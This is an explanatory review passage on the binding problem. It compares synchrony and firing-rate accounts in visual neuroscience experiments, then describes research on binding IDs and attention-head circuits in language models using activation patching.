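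A higher threshold does not solve this. Suppose the neuron fires only when it receives 80 spikes within 5 milliseconds. If its 1,000 neighbours raise their average rate from 10 to 16 spikes per second, they will send it that many without synchronising. The neuron would then respond the same way to the tag and to an ordinary change in firing rate, which is supposed to carry other information.

A narrower time window would help more, and von der Malsburg had suggested one of about 3 milliseconds. At a millisecond or less, coincidences become rare enough to stand out. Shadlen and Movshon knew of no biophysical evidence that cortical neurons could detect coincidences that precisely, although some neurons in the auditory brainstem can. William Softky had built a model neuron whose dendrites, the branches that receive input, pass on only very precise coincidences, but there was little evidence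 that real neurons work this way. Most experiments had found much looser synchrony, within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and some researchers counted peaks 50 milliseconds wide as synchrony.

Loose synchrony also limits the number of tags. One cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds. If each group of neurons needs 5 to 10 milliseconds of the cycle to itself, each cycle fits only two to five groups. That is enough to tag the red square and the blue circle, but not all the objects on a crowded street.

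### Problems with the recordings

Shadlen and Movshon counted only two cases of the best-known cat result in the 1989 paper, out of a much larger number of recordings. They also complained that later reports of synchrony, including Margaret Livingstone's 1996 work in squirrel monkeys, did not state whether a single bar had covered both receptive fields. *More Gamma More Predictions*, a later review, nevertheless cites Livingstone's results among the evidence that synchrony falls when two parallel bars replace one long bar.

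Even if the result is reliable, it has other possible explanations. Earlier recordings had shown that correlations between neurons weaken with distance. A long bar also excites the neurons between the two sites, and they may pass activity from one site to the other. When the bars moved in opposite directions, the receptive fields may have been less well aligned with the bars' paths, and the responses were less rhythmic. Either difference could lower the correlation, whether or not synchrony is involved in binding. The Singer group also found little or no correlation between sites that responded to differently oriented lines. Most objects have outlines that run in several directions, so the hypothesis has to explain how synchrony could bind the parts of such an outline.

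Two neurons can produce a peak in a cross-correlogram even if nothing coordinates their spikes from one millisecond to the next. This can happen if, on some trials, both become more excitable or a small eye movement makes both respond slightly later. Researchers usually correct for shared changes by pairing one neuron's spikes with the other's from a different trial and subtracting the resulting correlogram. This removes only changes that occur at the same point in every trial, so variation from trial to trial can still look like synchrony. Carlos Brody showed in 1999 how several such effects can produce convincing peaks.

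Laboratories also disagreed about how common the oscillations were. Singer's group and a few others found them in about half of their recordings, while most laboratories found them at 2% to 5% of sites. Peter König and colleagues, working with Singer, reported in 1995 that neurons more than about 2 millimetres apart were very rarely correlated unless they oscillated. If oscillations are rare, long-distance synchrony must be rare too, and it is hard to see how the brain could rely on it to perceive whole objects.

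Researchers often treated oscillation and synchrony as equivalent, partly because of the stimuli they used. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, a 2021 review, explains that moving bars and especially gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, increase both. Many later studies measured only oscillations, but a tag depends on when spikes arrive, and neurons can in principle coordinate their spikes without a rhythm.

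### Replies from Singer and Gray

Singer's group had already tried to answer some of these objections before the 1999 critique. Andreas Kreiter and Singer recorded from awake macaques in 1996 to address the concern that anaesthesia caused the correlations, and again found stronger correlations with one bar than with two. The neurons they recorded had overlapping receptive fields, so the experiment did not reproduce the long-distance synchrony of the cat recordings.

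Two other experiments addressed the complaint that nobody had measured what the animals saw. In 1994, Pieter Roelfsema, Singer and colleagues studied cats with a squint, which can cause amblyopia, a developmental loss of vision in one eye. Neurons driven by the weaker eye were less correlated with one another, but the group found no difference in how individual neurons responded, so poor synchrony might explain the poor vision. However, the difference in correlation was statistically significant in only two of four cats tested with bars and one of three tested with gratings. The cats also had serious visual problems in both eyes, which makes the comparison between eyes harder to interpret.

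In 1997, Pascal Fries, Singer and colleagues used binocular rivalry to study synchrony. When the two eyes receive different images, people usually see one image at a time, not a mixture. In cats with a squint, the group found stronger correlations among neurons responding to the presumably dominant eye and weaker correlations among those responding to the presumably suppressed one. They had determined which eye dominated by watching the cats' eye movements in separate sessions, under different viewing conditions, so the result links synchrony to what the cats probably saw but does not show what they perceived during the recordings.

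Singer, Engel and colleagues had also given conjunction cells a place in the theory in their 1997 paper *Neuronal assemblies*. They proposed that individual neurons represent elementary relations through their fixed connections, while the brain uses a complementary strategy for complex relations. The theory is therefore compatible with the existence of some conjunction cells, because synchrony has to handle only the combinations for which the brain has too few cells to use separate ones. The proposal does not explain how the brain reads the tag in those cases.

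Gray defended the hypothesis in the same issue of *Neuron* as the critique, in a paper titled *The temporal correlation hypothesis of visual feature integration: still alive and well* (Gray, 1999). His 1989 recordings suggest a partial answer to the objection that synchrony cannot compute a grouping. In those recordings, synchrony depended on the distance between neurons and on their preferred orientations. If neurons that are close together or have similar preferences are more strongly connected, their connections could do some of the grouping by determining which neurons synchronise.

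A standard model of two oscillators shows how. Let $\phi$ be the difference between their phases, $\Delta\omega$ the difference between their natural frequencies and $K$ the strength of the connection in each direction:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = \Delta\omega - 2K\sin\phi$$

The oscillators can settle into a fixed relationship only if $|\Delta\omega| \le 2K$, so a larger difference in frequency requires a stronger connection. *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, published in 2026, applies this idea to human vision. Differences in contrast make groups of neurons oscillate at different frequencies, and spacing affects how strongly they interact. The contrast and spacing of a texture predicted how well people could see a figure in it. So synchrony can help to compute a grouping when contrast and spacing are the relevant cues, but neither cue is enough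 to separate the overlapping arrows.

Shadlen and Movshon proposed using those arrows for a direct test. A monkey looks at a spot while several overlapping arrows appear, and a brief signal marks one end of one arrow. After a delay, the monkey has to look at the other end of that arrow, which it can do reliably only if it has grouped the parts correctly. The researchers record from two neurons in an early visual area and arrange the display so that the neurons' receptive fields fall either on the same arrow or on different ones. If the hypothesis is right, the neurons should fire more synchronous spikes when both fields are on the same arrow. On trials where the monkey looks at the wrong end, a change in synchrony should predict the mistake.

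## 1999 to 2025: tests in behaving animals and the firing-rate account

Roelfsema, who had recorded synchrony with Singer in the 1990s, worked with Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse on a test much like the one with arrows that Shadlen and Movshon had proposed. The three published it as *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex* (2004). A monkey looked at a small spot while two curves appeared. One curve, the target, ran from the spot to a red circle. The monkey had to find that circle by following the target and ignoring the other curve, and then look at it.

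The group recorded from V1 neurons with receptive fields at different points on the curves. Contrary to the synchrony hypothesis, two neurons on the same curve did not synchronise more than two neurons on different curves. Roelfsema reports that the neurons showed no gamma synchrony and that their spikes coincided only loosely, with peaks about 100 milliseconds wide in the cross-correlograms. The correlation coefficients were around 0.01 for both kinds of pair, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One of the three monkeys showed no synchrony at all. The group could also design displays in which grouping weakened synchrony.

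Firing rates were more informative. When one neuron fired more than usual on a trial, others tended to do the same, mainly because the monkey's attention fluctuated. This shared variation was strongest between neurons responding to the same object.

Some researchers have suggested that the slower alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles per second) binds neurons that are too far apart for gamma synchrony. Roelfsema points out that alpha weakens when a picture appears and when people attend to it, when binding should be happening. Some people also have no visible alpha peak in their brain recordings. Nobody seems to have tested how well these people bind features, but serious problems would be easy to notice.

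### Plaids, hidden objects and shared edges

Researchers can also use plaids to change the grouping while keeping the picture almost the same. A plaid is two sets of moving stripes, one on top of the other. Depending on the brightness of the points where the stripes cross, people see either one surface moving in an intermediate direction or two surfaces sliding over each other. In 2000, Miguel Castelo-Branco, Singer and colleagues reported that in anaesthetised cats, neurons with clearly different preferred directions synchronised only when the plaid should look like one surface.

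In 2003, Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner trained a monkey to report whether a plaid moved as one surface. They recorded from MT and found no consistent relation between synchrony and the kind of plaid. They tested only one animal, but Lima, Singer and colleagues also found no relation in *Synchronization Dynamics in Response to Plaid Stimuli in Monkey V1*. Single sets of stripes produced strong gamma oscillations in V1. Adding the second set sharply reduced these oscillations in the neurons' spikes, whether or not the plaid should have looked like a single surface. Most of the monkeys only had to watch a spot, so the group had to infer how they perceived the plaids. Singer's own laboratory nevertheless concluded that higher areas, rather than V1, probably bind the features needed to separate surfaces.

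Ben Palanca and Gregory DeAngelis noted in *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) that earlier studies had concentrated on neurons whose receptive fields overlapped or lay along one line. They sampled MT more broadly, used partly hidden objects and found that the synchrony of spikes depended little on grouping. Yi Dong and colleagues compared the same neurons' responses to two edges of one shape and to edges of two separate shapes, and found no difference in synchrony due to binding.

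A later experiment suggests why some laboratories found synchrony and others did not. Some neurons respond more strongly to an edge when the object it belongs to lies on a particular side, a property called border ownership. *Spike synchrony reveals emergence of proto-objects in visual cortex* used this property to infer which pairs of neurons belonged to the same grouping circuit, meaning they received feedback from the same source. Binding increased synchrony in those pairs but not in others. On this account, the feedback groups the edges by strengthening the neurons' responses, and synchrony is a side effect of their shared input.

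This synchrony was loose, on the order of tens of milliseconds, and it decreased when the monkey attended to the object. If synchrony bound an object's features together, it should not weaken when the animal attends to that object. *Disinhibitory circuit mediated by connections from vasoactive intestinal polypeptide to somatostatin interneurons* reproduces the decrease in a simulation where one class of inhibitory neurons suppresses another. There, attention can strengthen a neuron's signal about an object while making its spikes less synchronous with those of other neurons.

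### Spikes packed together or spread out

Even if neurons synchronise, the timing matters only if it affects the neurons that receive the spikes. Mark Histed and John Maunsell tested this in mice with optogenetics, a technique that controls neurons with light by giving them genes for light-sensitive proteins. The mice had to detect a pulse of light delivered to V1, either a strong one lasting a few milliseconds or a weaker one lasting up to 100 milliseconds. The total light energy determined how many extra spikes the neurons fired, so a short pulse and a long one could produce the same number.

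The animals detected the light stimulation equally well whether the extra spikes came in one synchronous burst or were spread over 100 milliseconds. Pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference either. These results are hard to reconcile with the coincidence detectors that supporters of synchrony had proposed for reading the synchrony tag.

The experiment has two limits. Stimulating neurons directly with light does not drive them the way a picture does, as Roelfsema acknowledges. The mice only had to notice that V1 was more active, not work out which of its neurons belonged together. A brain could add up spikes over 100 milliseconds for detection and still use finer timing for grouping, although the monkey recordings give little sign that it does.

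### A label made of extra spikes

Roelfsema's alternative divides binding into two stages. In the first, signals pass quickly from V1 to higher areas, where neurons respond to combinations they have come to represent, which Roelfsema calls base groupings. A neuron tuned to zebras, for example, in effect groups a head, legs and stripes. But it responds to many different zebras, so its activity does not show which edges in the picture belong to the zebra there. Identifying those edges requires a second stage, incremental grouping, in which neurons representing the parts of one object raise their firing rates. The increase spreads through feedback from higher areas and through horizontal connections between neurons in the same area.

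The account gives a firing rate two jobs. If $b_i$ is neuron $i$'s ordinary response to the picture, its later response is

$$r_i = b_i + g_i m_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the neuron's feature belongs to the selected object and 0 otherwise, and $g_i$ is how strongly selection affects that neuron. When the red square is selected, $m_i$ is 1 for red and square and 0 for blue and circle. Firing-rate enhancement therefore works as a binding tag with only one value.

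In Roelfsema's account, a selected object can be distinguished from one that merely has high contrast because $g_i$ differs between neurons. Attention barely affects some V1 neurons, so they signal a curve's contrast reliably, while it strongly affects others. If two neurons have the same ordinary response $b$ but selection affects only the second, subtracting the first rate from the second leaves $g m$, the label. Researchers have decoded contrast and attention separately from the same V1 population during curve tracing.

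The curve-tracing recordings also show the label moving. V1 neurons at first respond about equally to the target and the other curve. The responses diverge at about 113 milliseconds for neurons near the start of the curve and 240 milliseconds for those near its end. In the frontal eye fields, which help plan eye movements, responses to the target rise at nearly the same time as in V1 and V4. The brain can therefore use the label to decide where to look. After an eye movement, the extra activity shifts to the neurons whose receptive fields now cover the object.

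The extra activity follows the shapes of objects closely. When a figure differs from its background only in the orientation of short lines, V1 neurons fire more if their receptive fields lie on the figure. For a U-shaped figure, the increase covers the whole U but not the gap between its legs. It also spreads between parts that touch, line up or have similar colours, which are cues that people use to group them.

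Lisa Kirchberger and colleagues tested whether the brain needs this later activity. They used light to silence V1 in mice that had to detect either a striped patch on a grey background or a figure defined by its texture. Silencing V1 from the start made the mice do badly at both tasks, as if they were nearly blind. When the researchers silenced V1 just after the first wave of signals, the mice could still detect the striped patch but not the textured figure. V1 therefore has to stay active longer when a figure must be separated from its background.

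This result is the best causal evidence for the second stage, but it does not separate the effect of firing rates from that of spike timing, because silencing a neuron removes both its extra spikes and any information in their timing. The case for rates over timing also depends on recordings that found a clear difference in firing rate and little relevant synchrony.

### How fast grouping spreads

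If a label spreads through an object, people should take longer to judge that two points belong together when the label has further to travel between them. Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016), in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, tested this with drawings of two objects. People looked at one point and decided whether a dot elsewhere was on the same object. In one set of drawings, the researchers had moved a few line segments in cartoons of animals and vehicles to make them hard to recognise.

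They proposed that grouping moves quickly through wide parts of an object and slowly through narrow ones. At each point $s$ on a path through the object, let $r(s)$ be the radius of the largest circle centred there that fits inside the outline. The reaction time is then

$$T = a + c\int \frac{ds}{r(s)}$$

where $a$ covers everything except grouping and $c$ sets the speed. Doubling the size of the picture doubles both the path length and the radius, so the predicted time stays the same. People's times for tracing curves likewise depend little on how far away they sit. The researchers call the circles growth cones and suggest that they correspond to receptive fields, with higher areas handling wide regions and lower areas handling narrow ones.

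They compared this model with three others, using the reaction times of 22 people to the altered cartoons:

| Model | What should make people slower | Correlation with reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Growth cone | A long path through narrow parts | 0.76 |
| Pixel by pixel | A long path inside the object, whatever its width | 0.36 |
| Straight line | A large distance between the two points | 0.29 |
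| Filling in | A dot far from the object's edge | −0.30 |

Each additional growth cone added about 24 milliseconds. The model also beat its rivals on plain cartoon outlines, where it explained 41% of the variation in reaction times, compared with 58% for the altered outlines. But it was no better than its rivals for detailed cartoons or colour pictures, which are closer to what people normally see. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that internal lines, colours and textures changed the speed of grouping, since they had calculated the circles from the outlines alone. Roelfsema later proposed that recognising an animal lets higher areas link its head, legs and tail directly. Either explanation could be true, but the 0.76 correlation was for unfamiliar shapes and isn't evidence about everyday scenes.

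### One object at a time

Firing-rate enhancement can label only one object at a time, a limit that synchrony would not have. Raising the rates for two objects would make it unclear again which features belong to which object. The brain might use a higher rate for one object and a medium rate for another, but Roelfsema finds it hard to imagine a mechanism that could select and pass on only the second-highest rate.

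Human behaviour fits the limit fairly well. Roos Houtkamp and Roelfsema found that people who had to trace several curves grouped only one at a time. People also struggle to respond to two signals in quick succession. The brain can begin processing both at once, but it must delay linking the second to an action. People still perceive the other objects in the meantime, because their base groupings remain.

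The firing-rate account therefore resembles feature integration theory in that attention binds one object at a time, but here attention spreads over an object's shape instead of a window of space. It can also select one of two objects in nearly the same place. Woodman describes recordings from a V4 neuron with two bars in its receptive field. If the monkey is searching for a red vertical bar, the neuron responds to that bar almost as though the other were absent. Later areas then receive mostly one object's features, which helps with the red square as well as with long curves.

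Most of the other evidence, however, concerns parts in different places. Attention raises firing rates in areas that represent colour, shape, motion and possible actions, so a raised rate could also serve as a label that joins different kinds of feature. It is less clear how an increase that starts in neurons for "red" reaches those for "square" and not those for "circle". The colour and shape neurons may both need to share information about location, or a conjunction cell may have to connect them.

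### The case for timing since 1999

In *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, Singer presented three objections to rate-based binding. First, raised rates cannot separate two groups of neurons that are active together in the same area. Second, rates also depend on the strength of a stimulus and on how well it suits the neuron. Third, cortical neurons fire so slowly that a rate carries little information over a short interval. Averaging over many neurons gives limited help because their random fluctuations are correlated.

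Roelfsema accepts the first objection as a limit on perception and answers the second by pointing to neurons that attention barely affects. The third objection is weaker against incremental grouping, which takes a few hundred milliseconds. It would be stronger if the brain had to bind new combinations within a few tens of milliseconds.

Singer's main positive evidence for synchrony is that it can separate two groups of neurons at once. When two bars with different orientations crossed each other's paths, neurons divided into two synchronous groups according to which bar they preferred. Their firing rates all rose equally, so a decoder that used only rates would have missed the division. Singer adds that neurons in awake animals often synchronise in short, irregular bursts, which critics who look for long oscillations can miss. This objection does not apply to the curve-tracing result, which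 came from counting coincident spikes.

Singer replies that V1 neurons represent only elementary features, so synchrony there should not be expected to join everything in an object. According to the review, object attributes are bound in higher areas, where neurons already respond to characteristic combinations. That would explain some of the negative results in V1, but not those in MT, and it gives conjunction cells a larger role in binding.

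Recordings from awake monkeys also provide some support. *Collinear Stimuli Induce Local and Cross-Areal Coherence in the Visual Cortex* reports that activity in V1 and V2 became more coordinated when picture elements lined up, although the overall response did not increase in several of the recorded regions. The coordination was in the alpha range and in signals from whole populations of neurons, so the finding supports a link between grouping and timing, but not a code made of precisely timed spikes.

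In 2005, Pascal Fries proposed a different role for synchrony in a theory called communication through coherence, which he revised in 2015. An oscillating group of neurons is easier to excite at some points in its cycle than at others, so spikes from another area have a larger effect when they arrive at those points. By adjusting the timing, the brain could let signals about one object through and block signals about another. It might also use separate phases to keep several channels open.

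Markus Siegel and colleagues found a signal of this sort in monkeys that had to remember two items. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and decoded each item at different phases of the gamma cycle. Decoding was about 7% better at the best phase than at the worst, and the best phases for the two items were about 5 milliseconds apart. Roelfsema replies that both items could be decoded at every phase with more than 90% of the maximum accuracy. The phase carried some information, but a receiver that sampled the activity at only one phase would still have picked up both items.

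Distance is another difficulty. Gamma synchrony fades to nothing within a few millimetres, while the parts of a large object can activate places in human V1 that are centimetres apart. Synchrony between areas is weak even when they are at close stages of processing. Xiaoxuan Jia and colleagues found gamma synchrony between spikes in V1 and V2 only when the neurons' receptive fields overlapped, and the V2 spikes came about 3 milliseconds later. If three more stages each added the same delay, the total would be 12 milliseconds, almost half of a 25-millisecond gamma cycle. Communication through coherence can allow for a fixed delay, but signals often reach an area by several routes of different lengths.

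Attention also affects gamma differently in different brain areas. *Attention Reduces Stimulus-Driven Gamma Frequency Oscillations and Spike Field Coherence in V1* found that attention weakened gamma synchrony in V1 but strengthened gamma oscillations in V4. The increases found elsewhere may partly reflect higher firing rates, since gamma and firing rates tend to rise together. Roelfsema also cites evidence that coherence between areas may result from communication rather than enable it.

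### Is there a special binding problem?

In 2012, Vincent Di Lollo objected that the binding problem rests on the assumption of separate feature modules. Scholte and de Haan later made the same objection and cited several kinds of evidence against such modules. In the visual cortex of ferrets, different combinations of orientation, length, direction and speed can activate the same groups of neurons. Large recordings in mice also showed neurons that help represent several features.

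Scholte and de Haan's study of more than 300 people with strokes tested eight visual properties, including colour, shape, motion and texture. It found no consistent link between poor colour perception and damage to V4, or between poor motion perception and damage to MT. The same methods did link damage to early visual areas with blind regions of the visual field, as expected, so they were sensitive enough to detect at least some effects. They also re-examined famous patients with seemingly isolated problems. M.S., known for colour blindness caused by brain damage, also had trouble recognising objects and faces and telling textures apart.

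One proposal is that the brain jointly represents features that usually occur together, such as the colours and textures of fruit, so it does not need to separate and rejoin them. On this view, illusory conjunctions occur because laboratory displays pair features arbitrarily and remove the usual clues. The proposal explains why familiar objects are easy to recognise, and it reduces the number of combinations a conjunction code must cover.

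Even a single neuron's response can be ambiguous if the neuron adds its responses to separate features. Suppose it fires 10 extra spikes for red and 10 for a square, whatever else is present. It then fires the same 20 extra spikes for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle. Neurons can distinguish the two pictures only if some of them respond to a red square differently from the sum of their responses to red and to a square.

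Natural regularities also can't show which features belong together when any pairing is plausible. Scholte and de Haan introduce the problem with a red car and a blue bicycle, but cars and bicycles come in both colours. For new or complex combinations, they accept that attention may increase neural activity, which is close to Roelfsema's view. They also say that deep neural networks avoid the binding problem because they never separate features. Roelfsema gives a counterexample from DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator, which sometimes produced a red zebra and a blue giraffe when asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe. Scholte and de Haan leave open how the brain creates coherent perception from distributed activity, and why networks can handle so many combinations without a separate unit for each.

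Researchers still hold all of these positions in some form. Roelfsema concludes that oscillations and synchrony are unrelated to binding. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* also favours rates, on the grounds that extra spikes make later neurons more likely to fire even without precise timing. Singer regards rates and timing as complementary. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* still treats binding as a real task for the visual system, including linking small features to the larger ones they form, such as eyes to a face. Experiments in which animals had to group what they saw support the firing-rate account best, but Roelfsema acknowledges that nobody yet knows which patterns of connections carry the extra activity to the right neurons.

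## 2023 and 2024: binding IDs in language models

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, change any of them and see how the answer changes, which nobody can do with a brain. Feng and Steinhardt used this approach to look for a binding tag. Their experiments and the two follow-ups described below date from 2023 and 2024. The models they used, mostly from Meta's LLaMA family, are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

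Their main task uses the passage about Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model's weights can supply the fact that Bangkok is Thailand's capital, but only the passage pairs Bob with Thailand, so the model has to form that pairing in its activations as it processes the text.

It could do so by copying the name "Bob" into the activations at "Thailand", since attention can carry information forward from an earlier word. It could also store nothing about the pairing and rely on the two words being close together. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it uses binding IDs instead:

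1. The model assigns one ID to the first person and country and another to the second, whatever the names and countries are.
2. The activations at each name contain the name and the ID of its pair.
3. The activations at each country contain the country and the ID of its pair.
4. To answer a question about a person, the model finds the country whose ID matches the person's.

They also proposed that the model combines content and ID by simple addition. For an entity $e$ (here a person) and an attribute $a$ (here a country) in pair $k$, the activations are

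$$z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ is the content vector and $b$ is the binding ID vector. The vectors $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ can differ, as long as the model can match them later. Addition works here because each word has its own vector, so each ID stays with its own content.

### Replacing and moving activations

The first test used the activation patching described earlier on LLaMA-30b, which has about 30 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the activations at "France" with those at "Italy" from a passage about Carol and Dave, the model favoured Rome for Alice and still favoured Bangkok for Bob. Replacing a name worked in the same way. When they replaced both Alice and France, the model connected Carol with Italy, and when asked about Alice, it gave roughly equal probability to every option. The information about a name extended to the next token,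 so they always replaced the activations at both the name and the token after it.

This result counts against the idea that the model copies each person's name into the activations at their country. The activations at "Italy" came from a passage in which Italy was Carol's country. If they had contained Carol's name and the model had relied on it, the model would have had no country to match with Alice.

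The replacement activations always went into the same place in the passage, though, so the model might still have paired words by their positions. Feng and Steinhardt could test this in LLaMA models, which encode position inside each attention layer by rotating the queries and keys through an angle that depends on the token's position. This let them change a word's apparent position without changing its activations. They shifted the apparent positions of the two names in small steps until the names had swapped places, then did the same with the two countries.

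Exchanging the names made almost no difference, although it should have given Alice Bangkok and Bob Paris if the pairing depended on apparent position. Exchanging the countries had a small, gradually increasing effect because the model became more likely to choose whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treated this as a bias and corrected for it by subtracting each country's median score across questions. The accuracies below include that correction.

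### Swapping the IDs

A more direct test is to change the ID and leave the content alone. The ID vectors themselves can't be measured separately, because any constant could be moved from $b$ to $f$ without changing their sum. The difference between two IDs can be estimated, by averaging over many passages with different countries:

$$d_A = \text{mean}(z_A \text{ in pair 2}) - \text{mean}(z_A \text{ in pair 1}) \approx b_A(2) - b_A(1)$$

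The content averages out and the difference between the IDs remains. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference, $d_A$, from 500 samples. They then added $d_A$ to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", which should give each country the other's ID. They did the same for the names with a separate difference vector.

| Change to the activations | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
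|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy means agreement with the original passage. A model guessing at random would score about 0.5, so a score near zero means the model consistently gave each person the other's city. Swapping both sets of IDs restored the right answers, which shows that the changes had not simply damaged the activations. The results with random vectors show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

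The model also used the swapped pairing in further reasoning. In a harder task, the passage placed Elizabeth in the capital of France, and the question included the colour liked by the person living in each city, such as tan for Paris and rust for Edinburgh. To name the colour Elizabeth likes, the model had to go from Elizabeth to France, to Paris and then to tan. LLaMA-65b answered correctly 73% to 79% of the time. Swapping one set of IDs reduced this to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both brought it back to between 71% and 77%.

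### When two IDs are close together

To see which vectors can serve as IDs, Feng and Steinhardt first gave both pairs in a passage the same ID, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added different combinations of the difference vectors to each pair. In LLaMA-13b, accuracy was near 50% when the two new IDs were close together and high when they were far apart. Combinations that the model would not normally produce, including some with negative weights, also worked. The IDs therefore seem to lie in a continuous space, where the distance between two IDs determines how well the model can tell them apart.

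Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some attention heads compare the IDs. A small example shows why that would make close IDs hard to distinguish. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that a head's query and key matrices discard the content and keep only a two-number tag, and that the score for a match is four times the dot product of the tags. Alice and France have the tag $t_1 = (1, 0)$, and Bob and Thailand have the tag $t_2 = (0, 1)$. When the question is about Alice, the share of attention that goes to France is

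$$a_{France} = \frac{e^{4\,t_1 \cdot t_1}}{e^{4\,t_1 \cdot t_1} + e^{4\,t_1 \cdot t_2}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.98$$

Moving the second tag changes only the dot product $t_1 \cdot t_2$:

| Tag of Bob and Thailand | Dot product with $t_1$ | Attention to France |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 99.97% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 98% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 83% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 50% |

With the tag (0.6, 0.8), the head still copies mostly from France, but 17% now comes from Thailand. Adding a third pair with the tag (0.6, −0.8) would reduce France's share to 71%. An item with a close neighbour on each side is therefore harder to retrieve than one with a single close neighbour.

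Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, later tested whether heads match IDs in this way. They gave the model passages in which three objects were put in three boxes and the contents of two boxes were swapped, then asked what one of them contained. They found a group of heads that direct the model to the right object, and shifted the binding ID in the heads' queries, in their keys or in both. If the heads work by matching IDs, shifting only the queries or only the keys should redirect attention to another object, and if both are shifted, the two changes should cancel out.

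The table shows how often the most attended ID switched to the new one:

| Model | Queries shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 47% | 31% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama-8B | 6% | 36% | 27% | 12% |

Google's Gemma-9B behaved as the example predicts. In Llama-8B, changing the queries had no more effect than a random change, and shifts applied to both queries and keys didn't cancel out. Matching tags in queries and keys therefore describes the Gemma family well but is an incomplete description of the Llama family, where binding IDs were discovered. Oh and Demberg note that their method assumes the IDs are roughly linear and could miss information stored in another form.

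### How general binding IDs are

The same swaps worked in every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tried from two families of open models, LLaMA and Pythia, and they worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether different tasks share the same IDs. In passages with three people and three countries, they replaced the differences between the IDs with differences estimated from other tasks.

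| Source of the ID vectors | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| The same task with both names before both countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No vector | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Chance performance is 0.33. The coloured-shapes task is a written version of the red square and the blue circle, in which passages state the colour of each shape. IDs from those passages still let the model match most people to the right countries, so the IDs can't be specific to people, places or the word "lives". The version with the names first doesn't give each person a separate phrase with their country, which suggests that the IDs don't depend on grammar alone. Results were worst for the biographies, but each biography was usually a whole sentence, so its information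 was spread over many tokens and a method designed for single words was likely to miss much of it.

Models use another mechanism for some tasks. Feng and Steinhardt gave a model two labelled options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task with the options first, so they used Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions. They then copied activations from a passage with the labels exchanged, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". Copying only the activations at the end of each option's text reversed almost all of the answers, even though that text was identical in both passages.

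Binding IDs would not produce this result. "Negative" is the first option in both passages, so its content and its ID are the same in both, and copying them should change nothing. The activations must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. Their experiments ruled it out for Alice and France, so a model's architecture evidently permits both methods.

Networks can form binding IDs without attention. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens. Each sequence contained two entity-attribute pairs, then repeated one of the entities, and the network had to supply that entity's attribute. When they swapped the ID at the repeated entity, both a transformer and a plain network with no attention layers gave the other pair's attribute every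 time.

The training data made more difference than the architecture. The swap worked 23% of the time in networks trained with a vocabulary of five tokens, and 44% of the time when every token had appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute. Li and Webb conclude that varied data make a network more likely to learn abstract IDs because they make it harder to succeed by learning facts about particular tokens. How the network without attention uses its IDs is still unknown.

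### The circuit that finds the object in a box

The swaps show that binding IDs affect the answer, but they don't show which parts of the model use them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced these parts in Llama-7B in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Each passage listed seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The object came before the box in the list and after it in the final sentence, so the model could not complete the sentence by finding the same string of words and copying what followed.

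To find the relevant attention heads, they replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a passage with random boxes and objects, and measured how much the probability of the right object fell. They kept 72 heads, in four groups that work in sequence:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box's label in the list | Collect information from that part of the list |
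| Position detectors | 20 | The box's label in the final sentence | Use that information to determine the object's position |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last word | Bring the position to the last word |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last word | Use the position to attend to the object and copy it |

When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the 72-head circuit with its average, the model still chose the right object 66% of the time, the same as the full model. Choosing a box at random would give 14%, and random sets of 72 heads scored zero. With the value fetchers removed, however, the full model still scored 19% while the circuit alone scored zero, so heads outside the circuit must help or take over when the value fetchers are missing.

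Prakash and colleagues named the two middle groups based on a test of what information they pass on. The test uses pairs of passages in which each possible kind of information would lead to a different answer. This method comes from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), which traced the copying of variables' values to nine attention heads and one other component.

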